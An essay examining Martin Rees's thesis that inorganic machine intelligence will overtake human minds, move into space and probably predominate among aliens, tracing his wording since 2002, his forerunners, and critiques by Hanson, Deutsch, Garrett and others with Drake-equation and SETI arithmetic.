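# Martin Rees's thesis that the far future belongs to inorganic intelligence

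## What Rees claims and where the idea came from

Martin Rees, a British cosmologist, thinks human beings are an early and short-lived kind of intelligence. He expects machines to overtake biological minds within a few centuries, to move out into space, and to go on developing there for billions of years. He calls such machines "inorganic" intelligence, meaning minds that run on electronic or other non-living hardware. He also often uses the broader term "posthuman" for any descendant of humanity, by birth or by design, that has changed too much to count as human. A posthuman could be organic, electronic or a mixture.

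Rees became known as a scientist for his work on quasars, black holes and the formation of galaxies, most of it done at Cambridge. He headed the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, between 2005 and 2010, and spent eight years from 2004 as Master of Trinity, one of Cambridge's colleges. He also co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival. He was Astronomer Royal from 1995 to 2025, and most of his articles on machine intelligence appear with that title under his name. Fox (2026), in *Martin Rees*, a report on a recent podcast interview, calls him the former Astronomer Royal.

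Rees trained in astrophysics, not computing, and his argument starts from astronomy. When Robert McLachlan asked whether cosmology had shaped his view of the present, Rees answered that cosmologists differ from other people mainly in their awareness of the far future (McLachlan, 2019, *On the future*). The Sun formed 4.5 billion years ago and has about six billion years of fuel left, so it is less than halfway through its life. The universe will outlast it, perhaps forever. In *Deep Time And The Far Future*, Rees said that no astronomer could share the view, held by most people who accept evolution, that humans are its culmination. He said humans may not even be at the halfway stage.

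That much is hard to dispute, but it does not get anyone to machines. A long future makes it likely that humanity's descendants will be very unlike humanity, and in the same short essay Rees left open whether they would be "organic or inorganic". The thesis needs more than deep time, and it comes apart into four claims:

1. Machines will surpass human minds.
2. The most powerful minds of the future will be inorganic.
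3. Those minds will live mainly in space, away from Earth.
4. Wherever intelligence arose earlier than it did here, the same thing has probably happened already.

Someone could accept some of these claims and reject the rest. Machines might surpass unaided humans but be surpassed by engineered brains of living tissue. Powerful computers might stay on Earth, near their power stations and their makers. The claim about other worlds requires all the earlier claims to be true in general, and also requires that life and intelligence have arisen elsewhere, on which Rees is openly agnostic.

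### How the wording changed

Rees wrote about the remote future long before he wrote about machines. In 1968 he published a short paper, subtitled "an Eschatological Study", on how a collapsing universe would end. The machine idea was in print by January 2002, in *The science of eternity*, an essay for the British monthly Prospect. There he suggested that the future "may lie in artefacts created by us", which would be descended from humanity in some sense and direct their own development. He added that such entities might regard the death of the Sun as a minor matter. The essay also mentioned that many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so life around them would have had a head start. Rees used this point to sharpen the question of why no aliens have turned up, but he had not yet used it to argue that aliens would be machines.

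Over the next decade he wrote more about altered humans than about their electronic replacements. In 2003 he warned in Times Higher Education that this century's mistakes could cut off life's "human and posthuman future". In *We Should Take the 'Posthuman' Era Seriously*, Rees (2008) wrote that this era might be only centuries away and admitted that he had once thought such ideas irrelevant to practical discussion. The causes he listed were mostly drugs, brain implants and deliberate modification of the species.

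In 2013 Rees published an essay in the Telegraph that shared passages with "To the Ends of the Universe", his contribution to the book *Starship Century*. Bignell (2013) reported the essay's main forecasts in *Gazing into the future*: tiny robotic craft would map the whole Solar System by 2100, and only posthumans, deliberately modified and able to hibernate, would travel to other stars. The extracts in Gizmodo's *Astronomer Martin Rees explains how posthumans will colonize space* describe these travellers as immortal and say that posthuman intelligence would have computers able to simulate entire worlds. They do not specify what the travellers would be made of.

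By 2015 Rees had set out all four claims in about a page, in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015), his answer to that year's question from Edge, an online forum for scientists. He wrote that human thought would prove a "transient and primitive precursor" to a culture of machines, that interplanetary and interstellar space would suit those machines better than Earth does, and that aliens with a head start had probably left the organic stage long ago. He did not insist on a date, remarking that cautious people think in centuries where others think in decades.

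That October, in *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (2015), an article for the magazine Nautilus, Rees wrote a sentence he has reused ever since. It may be only "one or two more centuries", he said, before inorganic intelligence overtakes or transcends humans, and that intelligence "will then persist" and evolve for billions of years. Rees has never chosen between the two verbs. Overtaking implies a rival, whereas people who merge with their machines might be said to transcend themselves.

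Rees's estimate of the timing has barely changed. His 2021 article for The Conversation, *SETI*, again gave one or two more centuries, as did *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, which he and the astrophysicist Mario Livio wrote for Scientific American in 2023. The exception is his chapter for BBVA OpenMind, from about 2016, which gives "a few more centuries". The difference means little, because Rees always qualifies the forecast with "may" and offers no calculation to support it.

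Rees's wording on how long the machines will last has varied, but this probably does not reflect a gradual retreat. The "will then persist" of 2015 became "could then persist" in the BBVA chapter and "might then persist" in the 2023 article with Livio. However, *Why First Contact Could Be With Artificial Life*, Rees's undated editorial for the SETI League, a group of radio searchers, uses almost the same sentence with "will", on a page that the League last updated in October 2024. The article that uses "might" also has two authors, and the BBVA chapter that uses "could" also calls it "inevitable" that the long-range future lies with machines.

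He has wavered more over silicon itself. In a May 2017 talk, *Curtains For Us All?*, he expected the posthuman era to begin among settlers on Mars and to lead to beings "maybe electronic rather than organic". The next year he told NBC News, in an interview that Mind Matters (2018) quoted at length, that the key question was how far future intelligence would be flesh and blood and how far electronic. In the same interview he described "secular intelligent design", in which intelligent beings deliberately redesign themselves or their successors. He said this could produce something new in a few centuries, whereas Darwinian selection takes a few thousand centuries to make a species. In his book *On the Future*, also published in 2018, he wrote that we can have "zero confidence" that the dominant minds a few centuries from now will have any emotional resonance with us, a line that the New Statesman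 (2022) picked out. The 2015 title is therefore a stronger version of a view that Rees often states more loosely. He seems confident that humans will be superseded, but rather less confident about what their successors will be made of.

Rees's latest remarks are consistent with his earlier ones. In August 2025 he appeared on Daniel Faggella's podcast about successors to humanity. The programme notes for The Trajectory's *Martin Rees* (2025) paraphrase him as believing that humanity is a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new, artificial kind of design. The episode's title, "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", reflects Rees's condition for welcoming the machines, which is that they be conscious. In the interview that Fox reported in November 2026, he spoke of posthumans able to live beyond Earth and asked whether humanity would destroy itself first.

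### Forerunners

None of the four claims originated with Rees. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler sent a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals or plants, and that humans would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed. Rees also relies heavily on the comparison of speeds, but he doesn't share Butler's remedy.

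The scale of Rees's thesis comes from Olaf Stapledon, the British philosopher and novelist. His *Last and First Men* (1930) follows eighteen successive human species, several of them designed by the species before, over some two billion years. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of astronomy Steven Dick (2003) uses "Stapledonian" for reasoning that allows for biology and culture evolving over astronomical time, and he applies it to argue that most intelligence in the universe may by now be artificial. Dick took one of the numbers in that argument, the age of the Galaxy's oldest stars, from a 1997 work by Rees.

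Dick also identifies earlier writers who came close to the idea. Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway raised the possibility of a universe of artificial minds in *Intelligence in the Universe* (1966). In the same year, the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii and the American Carl Sagan published *Intelligent Life in the Universe*, a founding text for SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. They reasoned that other civilisations would usually be much older than ours, and wiser. In Dick's judgement, SETI researchers did not take this reasoning far enough, because they still imagined aliens as a more advanced version of ourselves. Rees drops that assumption in his fourth claim.

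The closest match to Rees's thesis is in *Mind Children* (1988), by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec expected robots of human intelligence within about fifty years and regarded them as humanity's offspring, who would inherit the future as children do. Rees also describes machines as our descendants, writing of artefacts "descended from us" and of "electronic progeny", but he has never adopted Moravec's timetable.

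Rees himself tends to mention other, mostly literary predecessors. He opened a New Statesman essay, *Martin Rees* (2014), with a lecture that H. G. Wells gave in 1902, crediting Wells with seeing that humans are not the culmination of life. The Prospect essay mentions Arthur C. Clarke on the long twilight after the stars fade, the intelligent gas cloud in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*, and the physicist Freeman Dyson, who in the 1970s tried to work out whether some form of life could go on thinking for ever on a finite store of energy. Rees's contribution was mainly to state the idea compactly, as a scientist of great standing, and to join the parts about Earth and the parts about aliens into a single argument.

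### The condition

Rees is also well known for doubting that civilisation will survive the century. He planned to call his 2003 book *Our Final Century?*, but his British publisher dropped the question mark and his American publisher changed the title to *Our Final Hour*, as he recounts in *How soon will robots take over the world?* (Rees, 2015). The physicist Robert Park's review of the book, *End of the world?* in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes Rees's famous estimate that "our present civilization on Earth" has at best a fifty-fifty chance of lasting until 2100. The estimate is about civilisation, though people sometimes repeat it as an even chance of human extinction. Civilisation could collapse and leave many survivors, who might rebuild. Rees was still giving about the same odds when he spoke to the Long Now Foundation in 2010.

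In Rees's two forecasts, the dangerous century comes first, and machines take over during it or, more likely on his dates, after it. In the BBVA chapter he writes that the posthuman era beckons "if humans avoid self-destruction", so his "inevitable" in the same chapter must mean inevitable for a civilisation that survives. The 2003 estimate doesn't justify simply halving the probability of a machine future, because only a catastrophe that ended technology for good would prevent it, and a setback of a few hundred years makes little difference over billions of years.

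The hazards and the hopes also come from the same source, technology. Park lists engineered pathogens, runaway nanomachines and superintelligent computers among the book's main worries. In the Prospect essay, Rees suggested establishing self-sustaining communities away from Earth by about 2100 as insurance, so that no disaster on one planet could end humanity.

### The Drake equation and the Fermi paradox

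Two pieces of SETI vocabulary are needed to follow the claim about other worlds. The Drake equation, which the American astronomer Frank Drake devised in the early 1960s, is a way of estimating N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R is the number of suitable stars that form each year. The next five terms are the fraction of those stars with planets, the number of habitable planets in each such system, and the fractions of those planets on which life, intelligence and technology appear. The product of the first six terms is the rate at which detectable civilisations arise. L is how long each one stays detectable. If a new civilisation appeared every ten years and each stayed detectable for 10,000 years, there would be 1,000 at any moment, or 100,000 if each stayed detectable for a million years.

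Dick defines L as the whole lifetime of a technological civilisation, and almost nobody knows anything about it. He points out that the one data point is our own civilisation, which had been detectable by radio for about a century when he wrote. He adds that Sagan and Drake tended to guess about a million years, while some pessimists allowed 10,000. But a telescope can detect a civilisation only while it gives off some sign, so one that survives for a billion years in silence adds nothing to N.

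The Fermi paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. Dick reports an estimate that a civilisation with starships could spread across the Galaxy in a few million years. The Galaxy's oldest stars are at least ten billion years old, so there has been ample time for somebody to arrive, yet astronomers see no one. The physicist Frank Tipler concluded in the 1980s that no one else exists, and wanted the searches for other civilisations to stop.

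## Why Rees expects machines to overtake organic minds and leave Earth

Rees's claim about aliens generalises from what he expects to happen here, so the argument has to start on Earth. He doesn't lay it out in steps, but five premises recur in his articles:

1. Organic brains face chemical and metabolic limits on their size and processing power.
2. Electronic hardware does not face those limits.
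3. Deliberate design works much faster than natural selection.
4. The time ahead dwarfs any plausible delay.
5. Space suits machines and does not suit bodies.

If all five are true, the most powerful minds of the far future will probably be machines, and most of them will probably be beyond Earth.

### Brains and chips

In his Nautilus article, Rees wrote that humans may already be close to the limits of "wet" brains. He gave no figures, so the ones here are textbook values. A human brain uses about 20 watts, around a fifth of the body's energy at rest, though it makes up only about a fiftieth of the body's weight. Nerve signals are slow because they depend on charged atoms crossing cell membranes. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, and many are far slower. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, two million times as fast.

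Signal speed limits size too. A fast nerve signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. In that time, a signal in optical fibre travels 300 kilometres, so a computer the size of a small country could pass messages across itself as quickly as a brain does. Machines have an even larger advantage in power. A skull could not shed the heat of a few hundred extra watts. A gigawatt would run 50 million brains, and companies are now building AI campuses that each draw that much, according to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*.

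Brains do a great deal with 20 watts, while a single high-end AI chip draws several hundred. Rees writes that "no such limits" as those on brains constrain silicon, but machines have physical limits of their own. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, nearly all the energy a computer uses becomes heat, and no signal travels faster than light. The limit on signals complicates a thesis about space, because a radio message takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars and more than four years to reach the nearest star. A mind spread across the Solar System would be slow to reach decisions, and one spread among the stars would hardly be a single mind. But these limits are far above anything a brain can reach, and the first two premises seem sound as a comparison between computers and the brains that people have now.

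### A thousand years out of five billion

By the figures in Rees's 2018 interview, which Mind Matters quoted, deliberate design is roughly a thousand times faster than natural selection. The time still to come matters more to the argument than this factor does. Suppose the transition to machines takes 1,000 years, several times longer than Rees expects, and suppose the Sun has five billion years left, a little less than his usual figure of six:

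1,000 ÷ 5,000,000,000 = 1/5,000,000

If those five billion years were compressed into one calendar year, the transition would take about six seconds. Rees writes in Nautilus that the timescales of technological advance are less than a millionth of the time ahead, which would still be true of a transition lasting 4,000 years. His argument therefore doesn't depend on whether superhuman machines arrive in 2030 or 2500.

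This is a good reply to people who say that Rees is in too much of a hurry. It is no reply to people who doubt that the transition will happen at all. It's tempting to think that a very long future makes it almost certain, since even an unlikely event turns up if it gets enough chances. But that assumes civilisation lasts long enough to have the chances. Let *a* be the chance, in any given century, that machines take over, and let *b* be the chance that something rules this out for good, such as human extinction. If both chances stay constant and the future is long, the probability that the machines come first is

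*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

and the length of the future has dropped out. If *a* is 10% and *b* is 1%, the answer is about 91%. Swap the two and it is about 9%. So the fourth premise cannot carry the conclusion without some view about the hazards, which is the subject on which Rees is gloomiest.

The arithmetic also doesn't show what the successors will be made of, and Rees wavers on this. In Nautilus he allowed that interstellar travellers might be organic creatures who had "won the battle with death" or mastered hibernation. In an essay for Prospect, written well after the 2002 one, he said that the long-term future "probably" lies with electronic life, but he named both organic posthumans and intelligent machines as beings who might understand more than people can. In a 2021 passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Astronomer* (2021), he suggested that cyborgs, part living and part machine, could be a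 stage on the way to fully artificial minds.

The first two premises don't exclude these possibilities, because they compare computers with brains as they evolved. Nobody knows how good an engineered brain could be if it didn't have to fit through a birth canal or live on what a body can digest. A defender of Rees could reply that if the electronic part of a hybrid can keep growing and the living part can't, the living part will become a smaller and smaller share of the whole, until losing it makes little difference. That seems plausible to the extent that living tissue does nothing that electronics can't, but it requires a premise that is not among Rees's five.

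### The settlers on Mars

Rees suggests that the change would begin with a handful of people on Mars. In his 2017 talk, he said he suspected that people on Earth would want to regulate genetic modification and cyborg techniques for ethical and prudential reasons. Pioneers on Mars would be beyond the regulators' reach, and they would have a much stronger motive to alter themselves or their children because the planet is so hostile to human bodies. They would use whatever genetic and cyborg techniques existed by then, and might even download themselves into machines.

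In the last step of Rees's argument, the descendants of these settlers leave Mars too. He writes in *Why AI could be our best soldier* that a fully inorganic mind needs no atmosphere or even gravity, so such minds may go into deep space and develop powers there that we can't imagine. In the same article he calls it a dangerous delusion to look to space for an escape from Earth's problems, and he would give no public money to human spaceflight. He wants private adventurers to take the risks, and expects the rest of humanity to stay on Earth and remain human for a good while longer.

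The economist Robin Hanson thinks Rees has this backwards. His review of *On the Future*, posted on his blog Overcoming Bias as *On the Future by Rees*, quotes Rees's statement that he "certainly wouldn't wish for" such rapid changes on Earth. People and firms gain from being near suppliers, customers, skills and ideas, an effect economists call agglomeration externalities. Hanson therefore expects most economic activity to remain on Earth until Earth fills up and growth there has to slow. A great deal of posthuman change can happen before then. The changes will give large competitive advantages on Earth as well as in space, so Hanson sees little reason for regulation to differ much between the two. He suspects that Rees is reassuring readers, with little basis, that nothing need bother them if they stay on Earth.

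Hanson seems to be right about the starting point. A hostile planet gives Rees's settlers a motive to enhance themselves, but an early colony would depend on Earth for its chips, medicines and laboratory equipment, and its suppliers could attach conditions. People on Earth have motives too, because enhanced or artificial staff could give a firm or an army an edge.

The objection has much less force against the claim that machines will eventually live mostly in space, because Hanson's own argument holds only until Earth fills up. The world uses about 20 terawatts of energy, and the Earth intercepts roughly 170,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century, it would equal all of that sunlight in about 400 years, and waste heat would have stopped the growth well before then. Earth could fill up within Rees's timescale of a few centuries, or it could take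 fifty times as long if growth is slow, but over billions of years the outcome is the same.

Hanson also disputes Rees's claim that we can have "zero confidence" in emotional resonance with future minds. He thinks the mere possibility that human nature will become malleable is not enough to support this claim. He expects "a lot of resonance" because minds and institutions have huge inertia, and people at each point have an incentive to adopt changes that fit what already exists.

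The point about inertia is fair for the next few centuries, the period Rees was writing about. It weakens over longer periods, because inertia limits how large each change is but not how much the changes add up to. English changed slowly enough that every generation could talk to its grandparents, but a modern reader cannot follow *Beowulf* in the original. Hanson and Rees disagree about how fast the change will be at first, and neither gives a reason to expect it to stop.

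### Computing in orbit

In 2015 the fifth premise was pure speculation. By late 2026 several companies were trying to put AI hardware in space, which gives limited evidence about whether machines will favour it. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites, approved SpaceX's application to launch a million orbital data centres. SpaceX must have one in orbit by November 2033, half by 2038 and all by 2040 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). The satellites would measure 70 to 75 metres and orbit between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*).

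Orbital computing is still tiny in scale. Google launched its first test satellite on 1 October. It carries four AI chips but generates only about a kilowatt, so it can run just one chip at a time, for around 20 minutes a session. TechRadar reported that Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data centre energy, said computing in space could cost up to 100 times as much as on the ground. SpaceX warned investors that orbital data centres might never become commercially viable.

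Machines are harder to cool in space than its low temperature suggests, because a vacuum is an excellent insulator, as in a thermos flask. The physics blog nanoscale views explains this in *Data centers in space make no sense to me* (2026). A computer on the ground can pass its heat to air or water, but one in orbit has to radiate it away. In *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the physicist Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculates that each megawatt of computing needs 5,640 square metres of solar panels and 2,500 square metres of radiator, so each square metre of radiator gets rid of about 400 watts. At that ratio, a gigawatt campus would need 2.5 square kilometres of radiator.

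Launching all this equipment is the main expense. Turyshev assumes a total mass of about 40 kilograms per kilowatt. Infrastructure on the ground costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, so to match it an orbital operator could spend only $250 to $1,000 per kilogram on building and launching the spacecraft. The public price of a dedicated Falcon 9 launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that. In *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) are more hopeful. They find cooling "surprisingly manageable" and expect orbital computing to compete with today's ground-based centres within three to five years, if SpaceX's Starship becomes as reusable as they assume. Even so, they think orbital computing is unlikely to supply a meaningful share of computing before 2030. They also estimate that operators would need perhaps 38% more supporting hardware over five years, because nobody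 can replace failed chips in orbit.

In one sense, the plans fit Hanson's account better than Rees's. The machines would work for customers on the ground, and an orbit at 500 kilometres is closer to most people than the far side of their own country. Corio says that permits are the real bottleneck on Earth, and orbit is attractive partly because it avoids them, so computing is moving there because Earth is, in a small way, filling up. The wish to get away from regulators resembles that of Rees's Mars settlers, though SpaceX still had to ask a regulator for permission.

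Most of the obstacles, however, involve launching things from Earth and sending data back to it, and Rees's machines would do neither. In Nautilus he imagines robotic fabricators that build large structures in space from material mined from asteroids or the Moon, which would make the price of a Falcon 9 irrelevant. Heat would still be a problem, and so would power, since the intensity of sunlight falls with the square of the distance from the Sun. Near the Sun the machines would have more energy than Earth can offer, but in interstellar space, which Rees also calls a preferred arena, they would have almost none except what they carried. The fifth premise is therefore much more convincing for the inner Solar System than for interstellar space.

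### Is there anything humans could never understand?

Rees thinks machines will think more deeply than humans, as well as faster. He often compares us to monkeys, which have no idea what stars and galaxies are, and says we may be just as ignorant of some important feature of reality. The physicist David Deutsch attacked this comparison in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage that the forum post *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes at length.

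Deutsch argues that human understanding has no fixed limit. If humans lack only the speed and memory to understand something, they can make up the difference with computers, as they have done for centuries with pencil and paper. If they lack something that no tool could supply, then part of the world is in principle beyond human explanation, and he considers believing this equivalent to believing in the supernatural. He also guesses that any true AI would be a general-purpose explainer and hence a person, perhaps different from humans in speed but not in kind.

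In the later Prospect essay, Rees grants that any process is in principle computable, but argues that computing something is not the same as having "an insightful comprehension of it". A commenter on the forum post illustrates the difference with a person who has an endless notebook and endless time. That person could work through a gigantic calculation by rule and reach the correct result without being able to say anything about what it meant.

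Mathematics recently produced such a case. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous unsolved problem in the subject. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. Alpöge did not release a version for human readers. His attempt at one passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

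So mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true before they knew why. This seems to support Rees, but Deutsch can reasonably reply that people had been trying to understand it for only a few days. Mathematicians often find short, illuminating proofs of results whose first proofs were unwieldy, and they now have machines to help them look. The case also doesn't establish that Claude understands what the mathematicians don't. In Deutsch's view, a system that finds a proof but cannot explain it lacks the ability that matters.

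Rees and Deutsch also disagree less than they seem to. Rees claims in Prospect that some truths may be too complex for "unaided human brains", while Deutsch's claim is about humans with all the aids they can build. If those aids improve until they do most of the thinking, Deutsch's well-equipped human begins to resemble one of Rees's posthumans. Deutsch would still reject the suggestion in Nautilus that the products of future technology will surpass us as much as we surpass a bug. But he could accept that machines will overtake us, because a mind with no limit on what it can understand can still be slower than another.

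### The rate and the direction

In Nautilus, Rees wrote that few people doubt machines will surpass or enhance more and more human abilities, and that the disagreements are about "the rate of travel, not the direction of travel". This was an overstatement in 2015, when plenty of people doubted it, but the events of 2026 have made it much easier to defend. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a new solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow. Williams describes it as stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September. In Prospect, Rees had imagined a machine that found the recipe for a room-temperature superconductor, a discovery that would earn a scientist a Nobel prize. He said such a machine would have behaved as though it had insight, a standard machines have now reached in mathematics.

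Some people who take these results seriously still expect slow effects. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society is transformed. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for instance, patients still have to wait for clinical trials.

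Rees can accept all of this. He himself hopes that restraint on Earth will delay the machine era, but a delay of a century, or even ten, is negligible compared with the five billion years. To prove the thesis wrong, institutions would have to stop the transition permanently and everywhere, on Earth and beyond it, and no human institution has ever done anything comparable.

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with answers that are easy to check and how it performs on open-ended ones. A proof in Lean is easy to check because the computer either accepts it or doesn't. When Kapoor's team set frontier AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If that gap turned out to be permanent, machines would be excellent tools, but organic minds would still decide which questions were worth asking. Rees would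 then be wrong about whether machines will overtake organic minds, as well as how soon. There is little reason to think the gap is permanent, since machines were until recently poor at the checkable tasks too. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment regularly with newer models, and a run of accepted papers would be stronger evidence for Rees's thesis than a proof of another famous theorem.

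## What the thesis implies for the search for alien intelligence

Rees's claim about aliens depends on some of them having started a billion years or more before us, and the ages of planets support this. Ćirković and Bradbury (2006), in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, cite a calculation that the median Earth-like planet in the Galaxy is about 6.4 billion years old, nearly two billion years older than Earth. Rees also assumes that flesh-and-blood civilisations elsewhere last a few thousand years at most, as he expects ours to, while their machines can last for billions. If so, we would be very unlikely to observe aliens during what he calls the "brief sliver of time" before the machines take over.

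In Scientific American, Rees and Livio predict that anything a search finds will not be organic, will not have stayed on the planet where its biological precursors lived, and will have motives we cannot fathom. In his 2021 essay, Rees added that even the word "civilisation" may mislead, because it suggests a society of individuals and the alien could be a single integrated mind. These claims describe what we would probably find if we detected anything, so they could be right even if nobody is out there.

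### One civilisation in a million

Dick had published a fuller version of the argument in 2003, with three premises. The first is that the Galaxy's first civilisations could have appeared four or five billion years ago, if intelligence takes about as long to evolve elsewhere as it did here. The second is that a technological civilisation lasts more than 100 years and probably much longer. Dick thinks some part of the world would survive even a nuclear war with its technology intact. Comets and asteroids big enough to bring down civilisation arrive perhaps every 300,000 years, and people who had settled in space could survive those too.

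His third premise is that cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution and eventually produces something beyond biological intelligence. To support it he proposes an "Intelligence Principle", which makes the improvement of knowledge and intelligence the main driving force of culture. "To the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved", he writes, and a society that declines to do so puts itself in peril. He then matches the lifetime of a civilisation, L, to the stage it will have reached:

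| L | Stage | Prospects for SETI |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 years | Biological | Civilisations are scarce but comparable to ours, so radio searches could work |
| 100 to 1,000 years | Part machine, part biological | Mixed techniques |
| Over 1,000 years | Postbiological | Direct radio contact is unlikely |

Dick concludes that "we are in the minority", because if the biological stage lasts about a thousand years and intelligence has had about a billion years to develop, only one civilisation in a million is biological.

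The figure is a ratio of two durations, so it equals the share of civilisations only if every one of them makes the transition and its machines then survive for a billion years. Dick acknowledges that nobody has an accepted theory of cultural evolution, even for Earth, and his Intelligence Principle generalises from one species. But the conclusion that machines outnumber organic civilisations can hold under much more pessimistic assumptions than his.

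### Existing and being seen

Suppose one technological civilisation arises in the Galaxy every 10,000 years. Its organic phase lasts 10,000 years, only one in 1,000 produces lasting machines, and those machines survive for a billion years. As in the Drake equation, the number present at any time is the rate of arrival multiplied by the duration:

Organic: 1/10,000 × 10,000 = 1

Electronic: 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1,000,000,000 = 100

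Machines outnumber organic civilisations by 100 to 1, even though 999 civilisations in every 1,000 never make the transition to machine intelligence. The numbers are invented, but they show how Rees can be pessimistic about this century and still expect aliens to be electronic. With these durations, machines stay in the majority unless fewer than one civilisation in 100,000 makes the transition.

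However, this is a count of what exists, and a search finds only what it can detect. If machines are a hundred times harder to detect than organic civilisations, they lose their advantage in numbers, and the first detection is equally likely to be of either kind. If they are a thousand times harder to detect, the odds are ten to one that the first detection will be organic. Rees partly explains the lack of detections by suggesting that machines are quiet, but he also says that a detection would probably be of machines. The quieter machines are, the less reason he has to expect to find one first. Dick's table has the same problem, because the civilisations he thinks are most numerous are also the ones he thinks are least likely to be reached by radio.

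Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, puts numbers on how quickly a civilisation might drop out of sight. Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at Manchester, replaces L in the Drake equation with the time for which a civilisation's technology is of a kind we can detect. If technology grows exponentially at rate α, and we can detect it only between a lower level K_min and an upper level K_max, that time is

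τ = (1/α) × ln(K_max ÷ K_min)

Garrett puts the two levels a factor of a million apart, which is about twenty doublings. A civilisation whose technology doubles every 25 years, as he estimates ours did in the later twentieth century, is therefore detectable for about 500 years. If its technology doubles every year, as it might with self-improving machines, it is detectable for only about 20 years, so searches are more likely to find what he calls the "slow growers".

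In the invented Galaxy above, on average 0.05 organic civilisations with a 500-year window would be detectable at any moment, compared with 0.000002 machines with a 20-year window. A detection would then be 25,000 times more likely to be an organic civilisation than a machine, the reverse of Rees's prediction.

That is probably too harsh on Rees, because no technology can double every year for a billion years. Garrett accepts that growth may level off, and that civilisations might leave beacons running long after they have moved on to other methods. Whether we could detect an old machine depends on how it looks once it has stopped changing. It may have no use for radio, but if it runs on starlight it must give off heat. Rees's prediction is therefore more plausible for searches that look for heat or large structures than for those that listen for messages.

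### Quiet, contemplative lives

Machines that live for billions of years would have ample time to spread through the Galaxy. The astronomer Michael Hart estimated in 1975 that probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could do so in 650,000 to two million years, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). Rees and Livio still do not think long-lived machines seriously aggravate the Fermi paradox. They argue that natural selection made organic creatures competitive but will play no part in posthuman evolution, so our machine successors need not be aggressive or expansionist. These machines could last a billion years, "maybe leading quiet, contemplative lives".

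The Earth scientist Craig Walton disputes this in a post on the forum LessWrong, *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion*. Natural selection requires only copies that vary, pass on their differences and succeed at different rates, so it can act on machines as well as living things. A machine spreading among the stars would have to adapt its copies to local materials, and the speed of light would prevent it from keeping them all the same. Natural selection would resume because some copies would be better than others at making further copies.

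This might be preventable. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, points out that engineers already copy data with very few errors, and that a simple check could stop a faulty probe from working. Filling the Galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, one for each star. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, often without developing cancer. But such safeguards remove the problem that natural selection poses for Rees's thesis only by making expansion safer. Wiley also notes that a fully computerised population could travel in the same ships as its probes, exploring and colonising at once.

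The selection argument also has a gap, because selection acts only on machines that copy themselves and so cannot explain why they would start. Walton accepts that an AI determined not to evolve would have to stay at home. Rees therefore needs the machines to stay at home everywhere. If 100 civilisations decide independently and each has a 5% chance of expanding, the chance that none does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Even that figure is too high, because civilisations that died long ago could have sent probes too. At the rate in the example, 400 machine civilisations would have arisen over the past four billion years, and the chance that none expanded would be about one in a billion.

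In his review of *On the Future* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts more generally that much life is "hiding but inactive", because anything that uses energy and builds structures gains a competitive advantage and should look different from dead matter. Rees conceded in 2021 that aliens "could be expansionist", and that most people who have thought about the matter seem to expect this.

His best defence is to deny that the decisions are independent. If all advanced minds reason well, they may all find the same reason to stay put. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov made a similar argument in 2026, proposing that rational AI would reject galactic expansion if the main motives for it were prestige and romance. Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, replies in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) that a rational AI might refuse to build an empire and still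 want backups. He treats a backup as insurance, worth having whenever *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe at home, *V* is the value of what it would destroy and *c* is the cost of the backup. That cost would be tiny, since by his estimate sending a 10-kilogram probe to another star at 1% of the speed of light takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a one-gigawatt AI campus uses in half a day.

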